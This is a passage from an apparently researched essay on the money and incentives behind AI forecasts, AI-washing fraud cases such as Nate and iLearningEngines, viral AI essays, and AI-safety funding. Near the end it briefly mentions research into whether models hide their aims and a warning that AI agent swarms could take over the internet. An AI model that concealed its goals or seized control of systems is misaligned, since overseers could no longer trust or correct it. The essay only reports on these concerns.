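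The two estimates also cover different years. Acemoglu asks what firms will find worth automating in the next ten years. Goldman's ten-year period starts only when about half of businesses have adopted AI, and its economists noted that the productivity booms from electric motors and personal computers began about 20 years after the inventions. Both estimates could therefore be right if the gain is small in the first decade and large in the second.

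Goldman and Acemoglu disagree about what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Goldman assumes that most of them find jobs that are only slightly less productive, and points out that 60% of today's workers are in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Acemoglu says nobody knows yet where the new tasks will come from this time. His formula counts only savings on existing work, so it misses products and discoveries that people could not have made without AI. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a blog post that disputes his estimate, notes that many other academic economists expect much more growth than he does.

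Acemoglu does not sell AI advice, though a famously low estimate also brings its author attention. The Goldman economists certified that the bank's business had not influenced their views, but their disclosures add that the bank bases analysts' pay partly on its profits, including those from investment banking. The effect of one optimistic paper on an analyst's pay must be tiny, and economists trying to win business for the bank would be very unlikely to have left their result out of its main forecast.

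### What the consultancies sell

Consultancies have a more direct interest, because their readers are potential clients. Boston Consulting Group (BCG) said AI work brought in 25% of its 2025 revenue of $14.4 billion, or about $3.6 billion (Bloomberg, 2026). It also said its AI services had grown by 25% in a year (BCG, 2026).

Accenture's generative AI sales grew faster from a smaller base, with new orders rising from $300 million in 2023 to $5.9 billion in its 2025 financial year (S&P Global, 2025). Revenue lags behind orders, and CIO Dive put Accenture's AI revenue that year at $2.7 billion, triple the previous year's but only about 4% of the firm's total. If none of this work replaced other projects, the increase made up about two-fifths of the firm's revenue growth. In December 2025 Accenture reported $1.1 billion of AI revenue for one quarter and said it would stop publishing the number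 because AI was now part of most projects (Bardia, 2025, *Accenture AI revenue tops $1 bn in Sep-Nov*). McKinsey, a private partnership, publishes much less about its income.

These sales don't show that the forecasts worked as advertising. Companies wanted help with AI after ChatGPT appeared, and many would have called a consultant without hearing the $4.4 trillion forecast. A consultancy does best when AI is valuable but hard to use, so it can profit from both huge forecasts and disappointing results. Christoph Schweizer, BCG's chief executive, said that most chief executives struggle to get value from their AI investments and that "that's our sweet spot", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Consulting Giant BCG Hires 1,000 Staffers Amid Boom in AI Work* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Julie Sweet of Accenture also acknowledged that results had been "underwhelming for many" and gave this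 as a reason clients come to the firm.

PwC's *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (April 2025) forecasts at most about the same gain as the firm's earlier forecast, but by 2035, five years later. PwC also published lower scenarios of 8% and 1%, in which AI earns less trust and people cooperate less. The implication that up to 14 points of world output depend on trust and governance may be true, but it is very convenient for an auditor that advises companies on both. Cyprus Mail's *AI could boost global GDP by 15 per cent by 2035* (2025) also quotes PwC's estimate that $7.1 trillion of revenue would move between companies in 2025 alone. That estimate is aimed at executives who fear being left behind, since it mostly describes money that rivals might take from them.

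AI that worked as well as the boldest forecasts imply would hurt some of these firms. 钛媒体's *AI杀不死咨询公司* (2026) describes an IBM project in which six people using AI did work that used to take 30, and reports that the value of new IT outsourcing contracts in the United States fell by 23% in a year. The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026) reports that clients have noticed and are pressing Accenture and the largest accounting firms for savings. Accenture's revenue still grew by 5% in its 2026 financial year, to about $74.2 billion. Deloitte's grew by 3.8%, but growth in its technology business slowed (Business Quarter's *Deloitte technology growth slows amid AI shift*, 2026).

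### The claim that 95% of pilots failed

Dramatic claims that AI is useless spread too. The best-known comes from NANDA, an MIT project on networks of AI agents, which reported in 2025 that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had returned nothing. NANDA's researchers had their own interest in this claim, because companies that gave up on ordinary chatbots might turn to agents instead.

A failure rate depends heavily on which companies the researchers count. If 70 of 100 companies never run a serious trial, 24 run one without making money, and six make money, then 94% of the companies have seen no return, but one in five trials has made money. Headline writers will probably choose the 94% figure, though both are accurate.

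Whether AI pays off also depends on what counts as a return. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's yearly survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), describes organisations that are still trying to capture the benefits their workers get from using AI individually. If an employee finishes a report two hours early, the gain may never reach the company's accounts, and research that looks only at profit would count that as a failure.

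By 2026 a looser version of the claim was circulating. In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer writes that "the vast majority of companies are failing to see any return" on generative AI, citing several studies and surveys that he doesn't name. Scherer works at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, and his argument that AI is a bubble depends on the claim.

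Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, described three groups of firms in an interview written up for the Chinese outlet Yicai (冯, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*). Some firms have become less productive for now because they hired people to work out how to use AI. Most have not used it on any scale. Perhaps 10% have learned how to use it and gained a lot. Furman is optimistic because the other 90% can still catch up.

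### What economists have measured

By November 2026 the clearest economic effect of AI came from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what US output would have been without the boom. Spending on data centres above its earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US output. The building boom had therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. Furman notes that this estimate comes from a single model. It also covers spending on AI rather than the gains from using it, which were the subject of the famous forecasts. He finds the signs of those gains "debatable and not large".

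In the July interview, Furman guessed that AI had added a total of about half a percentage point to US productivity since the end of 2019, a period in which productivity grew by about 14%. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told the same reporter that he found no AI gain in total factor productivity, which had fallen in 2026. Federal Reserve staff economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that the effect so far was small and that the recent pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. By contrast, a Stanford expert in Ma (2026), *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, credits AI with a doubling of productivity growth in 2025.

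PwC's 2017 forecast that AI could make global GDP up to 14% higher in 2030 looks far off track. If the whole world had gained as much from AI as Furman guesses the United States has, AI would still need to add about three percentage points to global growth every year until 2030 to reach 14%. PwC can reply that it gave 14% as an upper limit.

A gain of half a point is about what Acemoglu would have predicted by now, but it doesn't refute Goldman, whose predicted decade of fast growth has not started. Carollo and colleagues found that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, and the gains have been delayed because businesses still need to change how they work. Goldman's economists did underestimate the technology. Current models easily handle studying international tax law, a level 6 task that is harder than Goldman's baseline assumed AI could do. Carollo and colleagues also cite the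 "apparent resolution" of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous questions in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

Investors are betting that AI will pay off soon. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expect them to spend about double that in 2026. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, calculate that this spending makes sense if the companies expect a boom that multiplies the AI sector's productivity by about 2.7. They add that the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't grow to match. BCG, which earns a quarter of its revenue from AI work, estimates that AI infrastructure will need $2.6 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and calls this feasible. That amount equals McKinsey's lower estimate of generative AI's annual value to business and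 is nearly 60% of its higher one.

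## Startups that overstate their AI

Investors who expect AI to earn trillions still have to choose which companies to back, usually without being able to inspect their software. Some founders have taken advantage of this by claiming to use AI when they don't, or to have better AI than they do. Regulators call this AI washing, after greenwashing, the practice of exaggerating a company's care for the environment. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) points out that AI claims, like environmental ones, are hard for outsiders to check. The paper distinguishes companies that use no AI from those that exaggerate how well their AI works without human help, for example by advertising a service as fully autonomous when people do part of the job.

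### Nate's automation rate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to speed up online shopping. A customer who found sneakers on a shop's website would tap once in Nate's app, and the app would choose the size, fill in the billing and shipping details and place the order. Saniger told investors that AI did all this. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued him, and federal prosecutors in New York charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty, so the claims about what happened inside the company are still allegations.

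Investors had reason to care whether software or people placed Nate's orders. If Nate paid people to enter each one, its costs would rise with every sale, while working software could handle a million orders for little more than the cost of a thousand.

The SEC's (2025) civil complaint quotes a pitch document that described Nate as "the first non-human executive assistant that can buy anything, anywhere". In February 2020 an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often a human had to get involved. He replied that automation succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, and in more than 99% on the sites that mattered most to Nate's target customers. The SEC alleges that contract workers, mostly in the Philippines, were then completing virtually every order by hand. Five weeks after that exchange, the fund invested $4 million. A few days earlier, another fund had invested $4 million after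 Saniger allegedly told it that an order took ten seconds on average.

Nate closed a second round in June 2021, raising about $34 million more. On 11 June an employee told Saniger in a Slack message that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the new investors.

The investors tried the product. According to the complaint, engineers stood by during demonstrations to make sure that test purchases went through, and the company used a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers would complete those people's orders promptly. Customers can't tell whether a person or software placed an order, so using the app didn't show investors which was doing the work. Saniger hid the automation figures from most employees and called them a "trade secret", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New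 York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. In autumn 2021 his engineers built bots to place some of the orders, but the bots worked only on websites they had been trained on. Saniger had told the first investors in his pitch that bots crash whenever a shop adds a new product.

In June 2022 the news site The Information cast doubt on Nate's AI. The company failed to complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all their money.

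In most of the cases so far, the evidence that a dramatic claim brought in money is its timing. The evidence in Nate's case is much stronger, because an investor asked for the figure before paying. The SEC also says that the AI claims were important to that fund's decision to invest another $5.4 million. Investors who have lost their entire investment have some reason to say that a lie persuaded them, but the email is hard to dismiss.

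Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and his $250,000 bond lets him live in Spain, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). *The First Real Test* (2026), a June review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, gives September as the deadline for pretrial motions and 5 November as the date of the next conference. The SEC's civil suit was further behind because the agency first had to serve the papers on him in Spain. Quinn Emanuel calls the criminal case the first about AI claims to move towards a trial instead of a settlement, so it would be the first in which the two sides argue over where exaggeration becomes fraud. The defence could point out that Saniger bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, which prosecutors accept, and that his 93% answer came with several conditions.

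### Regulators' other cases

The SEC's earliest cases of this kind were small. In March 2024 it announced settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia had said that its AI learned from clients' data how to spot successful businesses before they took off. The other firm, Global Predictions, had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. Later that year the SEC sued the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company that had gone public by promoting its AI software for detecting fake ad views. He had made up the software's results. He pleaded guilty to separate criminal charges, and a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison.

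The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers rather than shareholders. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply (FTC, 2024). Some involved false promises. According to the FTC, Ecommerce Empire Builders told people they could make millions from online shops, and in May 2025 its owner accepted a ban on selling business opportunities and agreed to hand over assets for refunds. The operation also covered companies whose AI could help others deceive, such as Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Everything-PR reported that two Republican commissioners cancelled the order against Rytr in December 2025, saying the complaint had not shown a violation and the order burdened innovation.

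Action against false claims continued after that reversal. In 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which had allegedly misled small businesses about how much they would earn with its products, and banned it from marketing business opportunities. In August the agency completed its orders against Cox Media Group and two partner firms, according to PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight*. They had sold small businesses a service called Active Listening, which they described as AI that could detect what people meant to buy. The orders forbid them to misrepresent how they collect and use voice data, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. Anyone who warned that advertisers' AI was eavesdropping on conversations would have been repeating a sales pitch that the FTC considered deceptive, which is close to Vinsel's original idea of criti-hype.

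The SEC and the Justice Department brought larger cases in 2026. In February a judge sentenced Ramil Palafox, the founder of PGI Global, to 20 years in prison. According to Nisli (2026) in a Berkeley law journal, he had raised about $198 million for an AI trading platform that did not exist, taken more than $57 million for himself and paid early investors with later investors' money. In May the SEC (2026) accused Nathan Fuller of raising about $12.3 million from about 150 people, partly by promising to trade cryptocurrency with AI bots. Frauds like these existed long before AI, but AI gave the promoters a new way to explain impossible profits.

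The biggest company among the 2026 cases was iLearningEngines, which sold AI training software. It reported about $421 million of revenue for 2023, and in April 2026 prosecutors alleged that at least 90% of this was fabricated. Executives had allegedly sent investors' and lenders' money to sham customers, who sent it back disguised as payments for sales. The shares had already fallen by more than half in August 2024 after a critical report from Hindenburg Research, which stood to profit from a fall in the price. Prosecutors later made largely the same accusations.

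Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) observes that the charges describe ordinary accounting fraud and have nothing to do with AI. Prosecutors nevertheless built their press release around the AI boom, and joked that what was truly artificial was the customers and revenues. An AI label can attract attention to a prosecution as well as to a company. Law firms such as Debevoise, which publish alerts about AI washing, also sell advice on how to avoid it.

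GenesisAI is the most relevant case for judging forecasts. The company raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 small investors for an online marketplace in AI products, and it projected yearly revenue of up to $250 million by 2024. The marketplace was in testing until 2022 and never became viable. The SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) alleges that the projections had no reasonable basis and that the company's claimed waiting list of customers did not exist. The SEC accused the company and its founder of negligence, a lesser charge than deliberate fraud. Without admitting the allegations, the founder agreed in August to pay about $109,000, or 2% of what the company had raised. Penalties of that size may not deter founders much, though the publicity might.

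Builder.ai, a London company that raised more than $450 million from investors including Microsoft, is often cited as the worst case of AI washing. It promised customers that they could order an app almost as easily as a pizza, with help from an AI assistant called Natasha. It collapsed in May 2025, after its sales turned out to be a fraction of what it had told creditors and a lender seized most of its cash. A story then spread online that Natasha was 700 engineers in India posing as a chatbot. Former employees told the newsletter *The Pragmatic Engineer* that this was false. The company had employed many human programmers but had also built real AI tools. It probably oversold them, as The Wall Street Journal had reported in 2019, but the stronger evidence of wrongdoing concerns its sales figures.

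### Whether an AI label raises money

The usual evidence that founders gain from an AI label is a 2019 report by MMC Ventures, a London venture capital firm. MMC looked at 2,830 European start-ups that databases or the companies themselves described as AI companies, and found no evidence that AI was important to the products of about 40% of them. It also reported that AI start-ups raised 15% to 50% more in each funding round than other technology companies.

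Neither figure shows how many founders lied. Outside databases had applied the label to many of the 40%, and founders have little reason to complain about a flattering mistake. The funding gap could also come entirely from the genuine AI companies, which may need more money for computing and specialist staff. Suppose genuine AI start-ups raise $13 million on average, while ordinary start-ups and those with only the label each raise $10 million. A group that is 60% genuine would average $11.8 million, a premium of 18%, even though the label had not helped the others raise more. A better test would compare start-ups that have the label but no AI with similar start-ups that have neither. MMC invests in AI companies, so it also gains from a reputation for identifying the genuine ones.

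Founders interviewed for *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gave mixed accounts of the AI label. One said there was "more attraction from investors if you are labeled as a AI company". Another warned that a company with ".ai" in its name loses credibility when its predictions are poor. Investors often asked founders how their AI worked, which suggests they do some checking, though Nate's investors checked too.

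Researchers have since tried to measure AI washing directly. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026), a study of Chinese companies, flags a company if its talk about AI ranks in the top 30% of its industry in a given quarter and its actual investment over the next four quarters is no higher than the industry median. This is a sensible way to find companies that talk more than they spend, but if talk and spending were unrelated, 15% of companies (30% of 50%) would meet both conditions by chance. The number of flagged companies therefore doesn't measure how common deception is. The method might also unfairly flag a company that rents its AI cheaply from a supplier.

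### Layoffs credited to AI

Established companies can also overstate their use of AI when they cut jobs. Investors would rather hear that software has replaced 1,000 workers than that the company hired too many people or lost customers. In October 2025 Amazon announced 14,000 office job cuts in a message that also called AI transformative, and much of the press blamed AI. Days later Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven", at least for now, and attributed them to the company's culture.

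US employers attributed about 55,000 of the roughly 1.2 million job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI, or less than 5%, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it can't separate jobs that AI replaced from cuts that employers blamed on AI but made for other reasons. When the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveyed businesses in its region that year, only 1% of service firms said they had laid anyone off because of AI in the previous six months. Businesses gain little from exaggerating in a confidential survey, so their answers are better evidence than press releases. Still, the survey covered all firms, including the many that had cut no jobs, and it doesn't show what share of the layoffs blamed on AI had other causes. The share of layoffs that AI actually causes has probably risen since, because AI has become much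 better at office work.

Sam Altman said in early 2026 that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. OpenAI has an interest in not being held responsible for unemployment, but his claim is consistent with the survey. An outsider could check an individual case by seeing whether the company cut the jobs its AI actually does, and whether it hired people for the same work a year later.

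### What the law punishes

US securities law forbids false statements about anything that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Nisli explains that this applies to a start-up pitching to three funds as much as to a company selling shares to the public. However, officials don't routinely review the pitches in private fundraising, so a fraud can go unnoticed until somebody complains. A journalist exposed the one at Nate. Nisli adds that the law is clearest when the claim is a specific number and much less clear when a founder exaggerates how good a real product is. Even victims with a strong complaint can lose. According to Miller & Chevalier (2026), which defended the former chief executive of iLearningEngines, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit by the company's investors in March 2026 because they had not adequately alleged misstatements or intent. Prosecutors charged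 him three weeks later.

Exaggerated dangers rarely lead to cases like these. Most doom claims are opinions about what may happen, and an investigator could look up Nate's automation rate but has no such figure to check for "AI could cause a catastrophe". A shareholder who believed an exaggerated warning and bought anyway has also usually lost nothing because of it, and the law mainly punishes companies for leaving risks out rather than for overstating them. But a trader who spreads false warnings to profit from a falling share price can commit fraud, and so can a company that raises money using invented test results that make its model look dangerously capable. Still, a founder who wanted to impress investors with little legal risk would be safer speculating that the technology might one day escape human control than claiming that it already completes 93% of orders.

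## Viral essays and negative headlines

Nate's founder needed to persuade a handful of investors, while writers and publishers make their claims to millions of people and can earn money even from readers who barely look at what they publish.

### How attention turns into income

If a warning about AI gets a million views and advertisers pay $10 per 1,000 views, the publisher earns $10,000, including money from readers who thought the piece was ridiculous. If one reader in 1,000 also subscribes at $10 a month, the subscriptions bring in $120,000 a year. These invented figures suggest why a writer might prefer a newsletter to advertising. Advertising rewards anything people click on, while subscribers pay for opinions they want to hear again, whether that AI will kill everyone or that it is a scam.

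Fame can also bring speaking fees, a book contract, customers for the writer's own company, or investors. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay forecasting human-level AI within a few years. He then started a hedge fund of the same name, which invested in chips and data centres and bet against business software. According to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026), an investor letter reported net returns of 439% through June. On 30 July he sold all the fund's publicly traded holdings to the hedge fund Citadel because he couldn't produce the collateral his banks demanded. The essay probably helped him attract investors, but it also tied his fortune to his forecast, so he stood to lose more from getting the timing wrong than most people who make dramatic claims about AI.

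### Testing headlines

Upworthy, a website famous for clickbait, tested its headlines by randomly showing visitors different ones for the same story and counting the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, which compared 53,699 headlines over more than 205 million views. It used a standard dictionary to count negative words, such as "wrong" and "awful", and positive ones, such as "love". Because every headline in an experiment led to the same story, the story's subject can't explain the differences in clicks between them.

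In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes to an average click rate of only 1.39%. For every 100,000 people who see a headline, about 1,390 click. One more negative word adds 32 clicks, three add about 98, and one positive word removes 14. At $10 per 1,000 article views, the 32 extra clicks are worth 32 cents. A publisher whose headlines appear a billion times a year would earn about $3,200 more from one extra negative word in each headline.

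The financial reward for gloomier wording is therefore real but tiny. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing fear would attract clicks, but fearful words slightly reduced clicks, while sad words increased them.

*When curiosity gaps backfire*, a 2025 reanalysis of Upworthy's experiments, found that headlines that withhold information to make people curious can also put them off. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) is consistent with Robertson's result. According to its introduction, such sharing would encourage journalists to write more negative articles. But the study compares different articles, so some of the effect may come from their subjects.

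None of this research is about AI in particular. Upworthy's archive ends in April 2015, and many of its stories were about social issues. Its headlines drew fewer clicks as the site got older, probably because readers tired of the style. The same could happen to warnings about AI. A news site could test whether the findings apply to AI by running an alarming and a calm headline on the same AI story.

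### Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening"

On 10 February 2026 Matt Shumer, who runs an AI company, posted a 5,000-word essay on X. Fortune printed a shorter version the next day. *Something big is happening in AI* (Shumer, 2026) compares the present to February 2020, just before Covid shut down much of the world, and predicts something "much, much bigger". Shumer's main evidence is his own job, in which he tells an AI what software he wants, leaves his computer for four hours and comes back to a finished product. He expects the same to happen to lawyers, accountants and anyone else who works on a screen. He advises readers to build up savings, pay $20 a month for a good AI model and spend an hour a day experimenting with it.

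QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026), a reposted interview, reported that the post had 73 million views by Thursday morning and warned that X's numbers are unreliable. In om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), the technology writer Om Malik put the count at over 75 million and was sure that very few people had read the whole post.

Shumer's company makes HyperWrite, an AI writing tool, and he also backs a chip maker, Etched, and AgentRelay, which helps AI models work together. He gains if more people use AI, and he warns them about it while telling them to buy it. Brown's *AI Industry’s Big Flaw* calls the essay a rallying cry for faster adoption. Shumer's own explanation, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Matt Shumer on his 50M-view AI essay* (2026), is that he wanted to explain the subject to his parents. Both explanations could be true. The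 version in Fortune recommends Claude and ChatGPT and never names HyperWrite, which would be strange in an advertisement, but it does invite readers to follow Shumer on X for advice about models. Sign-ups to HyperWrite that February would be better evidence of what he gained.

The essay had no clear effect on share prices. Two days after it appeared, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that AI might hurt (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). But Shumer had mentioned that software companies had already lost $1 trillion of value in a single week.

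Chilson and Frazier (2026) agree in *Something big is happening in AI* that AI can do long, complex tasks very quickly, but they call Shumer's tone and conclusions irresponsible. In *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, Pavón criticizes the comparison with Covid, arguing that a virus spreads whatever institutions do, while AI has to get through purchasing departments, regulators and questions of legal liability.

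Shumer's description of programming has proved largely accurate, since AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. His forecast for other office work has hardly begun to come true. Firms have been slow to adopt AI, which fits Pavón's argument. Shumer cited insiders who expected the change within one to five years, so his forecast could still come true as late as 2031.

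### Citrini's "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis"

On Sunday 22 February the investment newsletter Citrini Research published a fictional memo dated June 2028. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote it with the investor Alap Shah. They called it "a scenario, not a prediction", according to OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS*. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from a peak near 8,000 in October 2026.

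Citrini (2026) explains the collapse as a loop. A company cuts its spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, so its total costs fall by about 14%. The people it laid off spend less, so other companies sell less and cut costs by buying more AI. Most of the lost jobs are well paid, and Citrini says the top 10% of earners account for over half of consumer spending. Losing 2% of white-collar jobs would therefore cut optional spending by 3% to 4%. Software companies then default on their loans, and the losses reach life insurers that own the debt.

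Baseline Crypto's *Is the global intelligence crisis a crypto opportunity* reports that the memo had over 22 million views on X. On the Monday after its publication, shares in several companies it described as vulnerable fell sharply. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this might be the first market dip partly caused by self-published fiction. But Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) shows that investors had a lot of other bad news that day.

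| Share or index | Fall on 23 February | Explanation that market reports gave |
|---|---|---|
| DoorDash | 6.6% | Citrini's memo |
| American Express | 7.2% | Citrini's memo; fear that AI would reduce spending by high earners |
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic's news that Claude could modernise COBOL, an old programming language |
| KKR | 8.9% | Weak software companies; limits on withdrawals at another fund manager, Blue Owl |
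| Williams-Sonoma | 6.0% | President Trump's decision to raise a global tariff from 10% to 15% |
| S&P 500 | 1.0% | All of these |

The best evidence that the memo moved prices is the fall in DoorDash and American Express shares. Neither company depends much on imports or COBOL, yet both stocks fell about six percentage points more than the S&P 500. The memo's effect on the whole market is much harder to separate from that of the tariffs.

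Citrini sells subscriptions and promises subscribers that they will never have to ask "what's the trade?" It had over 119,000 subscribers, according to Oninvest, though that total probably includes free readers. In a LessWrong discussion of Citrini's memo *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a commenter said it cost $190 a month to comment on the memo. At that price, 1,000 new subscribers would pay $2.28 million a year.

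Citrini and Shah could also have profited from falling shares. GMT8 Press, a news-flash site, reports that Citrini denied betting against the companies it named, and that van Geelen would never have released the memo for free if he had known it could move the market. But 11 days earlier Citrini had told readers that money was moving from software into physical materials, and recommended shares that would benefit. It also said that for many software companies "the threat of a threat was enough to reprice them". A frightening memo about software could help that recommendation. Shah runs a fund that can bet on falling prices, according to Hidden Forces' *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, so his gain or loss would depend on what the fund held that day. Citrini later wrote that its hypothetical scenarios had brought death threats.

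The best-known rebuttal came from Citadel Securities, a trading firm. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the firm's strategist Frank Flight pointed out that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. He also argued that replacing office workers would require vastly more computing power, which would raise its price until people were cheaper for some tasks. Money saved on wages also stays in the economy, because companies and their owners spend it, invest it or pay it in tax.

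The last argument matters most. In Citrini's example, the company saves $30 million on wages and spends $15 million of it on AI, leaving $15 million as profit. Total demand falls only if the AI suppliers and shareholders spend and invest less of that money than the workers would have. This could happen, since rich people save a larger share of their income, but the scenario requires the gap to be large and the government to do little about it. Several LessWrong commenters thought the Federal Reserve could simply create money. Another replied that even a 5% chance of the authorities getting it wrong would matter to an investor. That is a fair defence, since the text claimed only to be a scenario. The job advertisements are a weaker objection, because they describe early 2026 and the memo's recession begins in 2027.

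So far the economy hasn't matched Citrini's scenario of a productivity boom followed by a crash. MUFG's *US Macro2Markets Outlook* put economic growth in the first quarter of 2026 at only 1.6%. It is too early to test the crash, because the memo has the United States in recession by the second quarter of 2027 and 487,000 people filing new unemployment claims in one week that summer or autumn.

### Books and newsletters for both sides

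*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, reached The New York Times bestseller list soon after its publication in September 2025. The Guardian's reviewer took the argument seriously, while The New York Times's was scathing. Bestseller lists don't give sales figures, but publishers typically pay authors 10% to 15% of a hardback's price. If the book sold 50,000 copies at $30, Yudkowsky and Soares would share $150,000 to $225,000, roughly what 100 subscribers paying $190 a month would bring Citrini in a year. The book may be worth more to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the non-profit that Soares leads, which depends on donations.

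Sceptical readers can buy *The AI Con* (2025) by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, and optimists can buy *Superagency* (2025) by Greg Beato and Reid Hoffman, who invests in AI companies. Sceptical newsletters compete for the same attention. In *Some of All Fears*, published in his subscription newsletter, Sharp (2026) writes about the people who warn of catastrophe that "some people are just crazy". That sentence probably pleases his subscribers more than it informs them. His practical arguments are better. He points out, for example, that launching nuclear weapons requires several people and that banks keep offline backups of their records.

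Sharp also calls the warnings "vague and unfalsifiable", but one of his examples is specific and testable. In September 2026 Dario Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anyone can check in September 2027 whether agents have come close to that capability.

### Predictions as news

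Amodei's prediction about jobs shows how a forecast can change as writers repeat it. Sharp recalls Amodei warning in 2025 that AI "could" soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Shumer, whose essay had many more readers, writes that Amodei has predicted AI "will" eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs.

In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, technology journalist Karl Bode (2026) blames the way media outlets earn money for how they covered Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. He accuses outlets that depend on advertising of repeating an unsupported claim and leaving out corruption and deregulation, which he considers the real danger. He says Sam Altman and Elon Musk then used the fear to call for a slowdown. Bode is right that a resignation is weak evidence that AI will cause extinction. But he repeatedly objects that software isn't about to become fully aware,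 and the usual warning about alignment concerns an AI with the wrong goals, which needn't be conscious. Bode also asks for paid subscriptions at the top of the article, so he has a financial reason to write vividly.

Journalists can reasonably reply that executives' predictions are news even when they are wrong, because executives decide how to spend hundreds of billions of dollars and their beliefs affect hiring and laws. Casey Newton, who writes the newsletter Platformer, has argued that dismissing AI as fake gives readers false comfort. He discloses that his partner works at Anthropic.

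Reporters respond best to a viral essay when they test its prediction. Robert Armstrong of the Financial Times criticised Citrini's memo, then asked the economist Robert Allen about a possible precedent. Allen had named "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose but wages stagnated. A similar pause wouldn't produce the crash Citrini described, but the period shows that workers can wait a long time for their share of the gains.

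Fortune also scrutinized the memo. On Monday, Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, called the scenario "scarily plausible" but listed reasons to doubt it. By Thursday, the same reporter was describing how Citadel Securities had demolished it. Fortune had likewise printed Shumer's essay and then a rebuttal nine days later, giving readers both sides and drawing traffic from each.

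## Campaigns funded by philanthropists and the AI industry

Unlike a newsletter, which needs thousands of paying readers, a campaign can run for years on one rich donor. Many organisations that warn about AI depend on a few philanthropists, and the biggest campaign against strict AI rules depends on an even smaller group of investors and executives.

### Who pays for the warnings

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest funders. Much of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Zhou (2026) reports in *U.S. "AI Doomsday"* that Coefficient's funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, when it made more than 200 grants. Zhou also reports that METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, received about $71 million in funding commitments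 within half a year in 2026, and that GovAI, which researches AI policy, spent $11.9 million in 2025.

Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, has long funded work on AI risk. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking AI labs to pause. In 2021, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time.

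Only part of the philanthropic money pays people to persuade the public, so counting all of it as the cost of a scare campaign is an exaggeration. A technical safety grant, for example, might pay for a study of whether models hide their aims, and the results could be alarming, reassuring or useless. The sums are still substantial. Coefficient's safety grants for 2025 alone came to more than twice what the two main AI super PAC networks spent on candidates in the 2026 elections.

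### The charge of a doom industry

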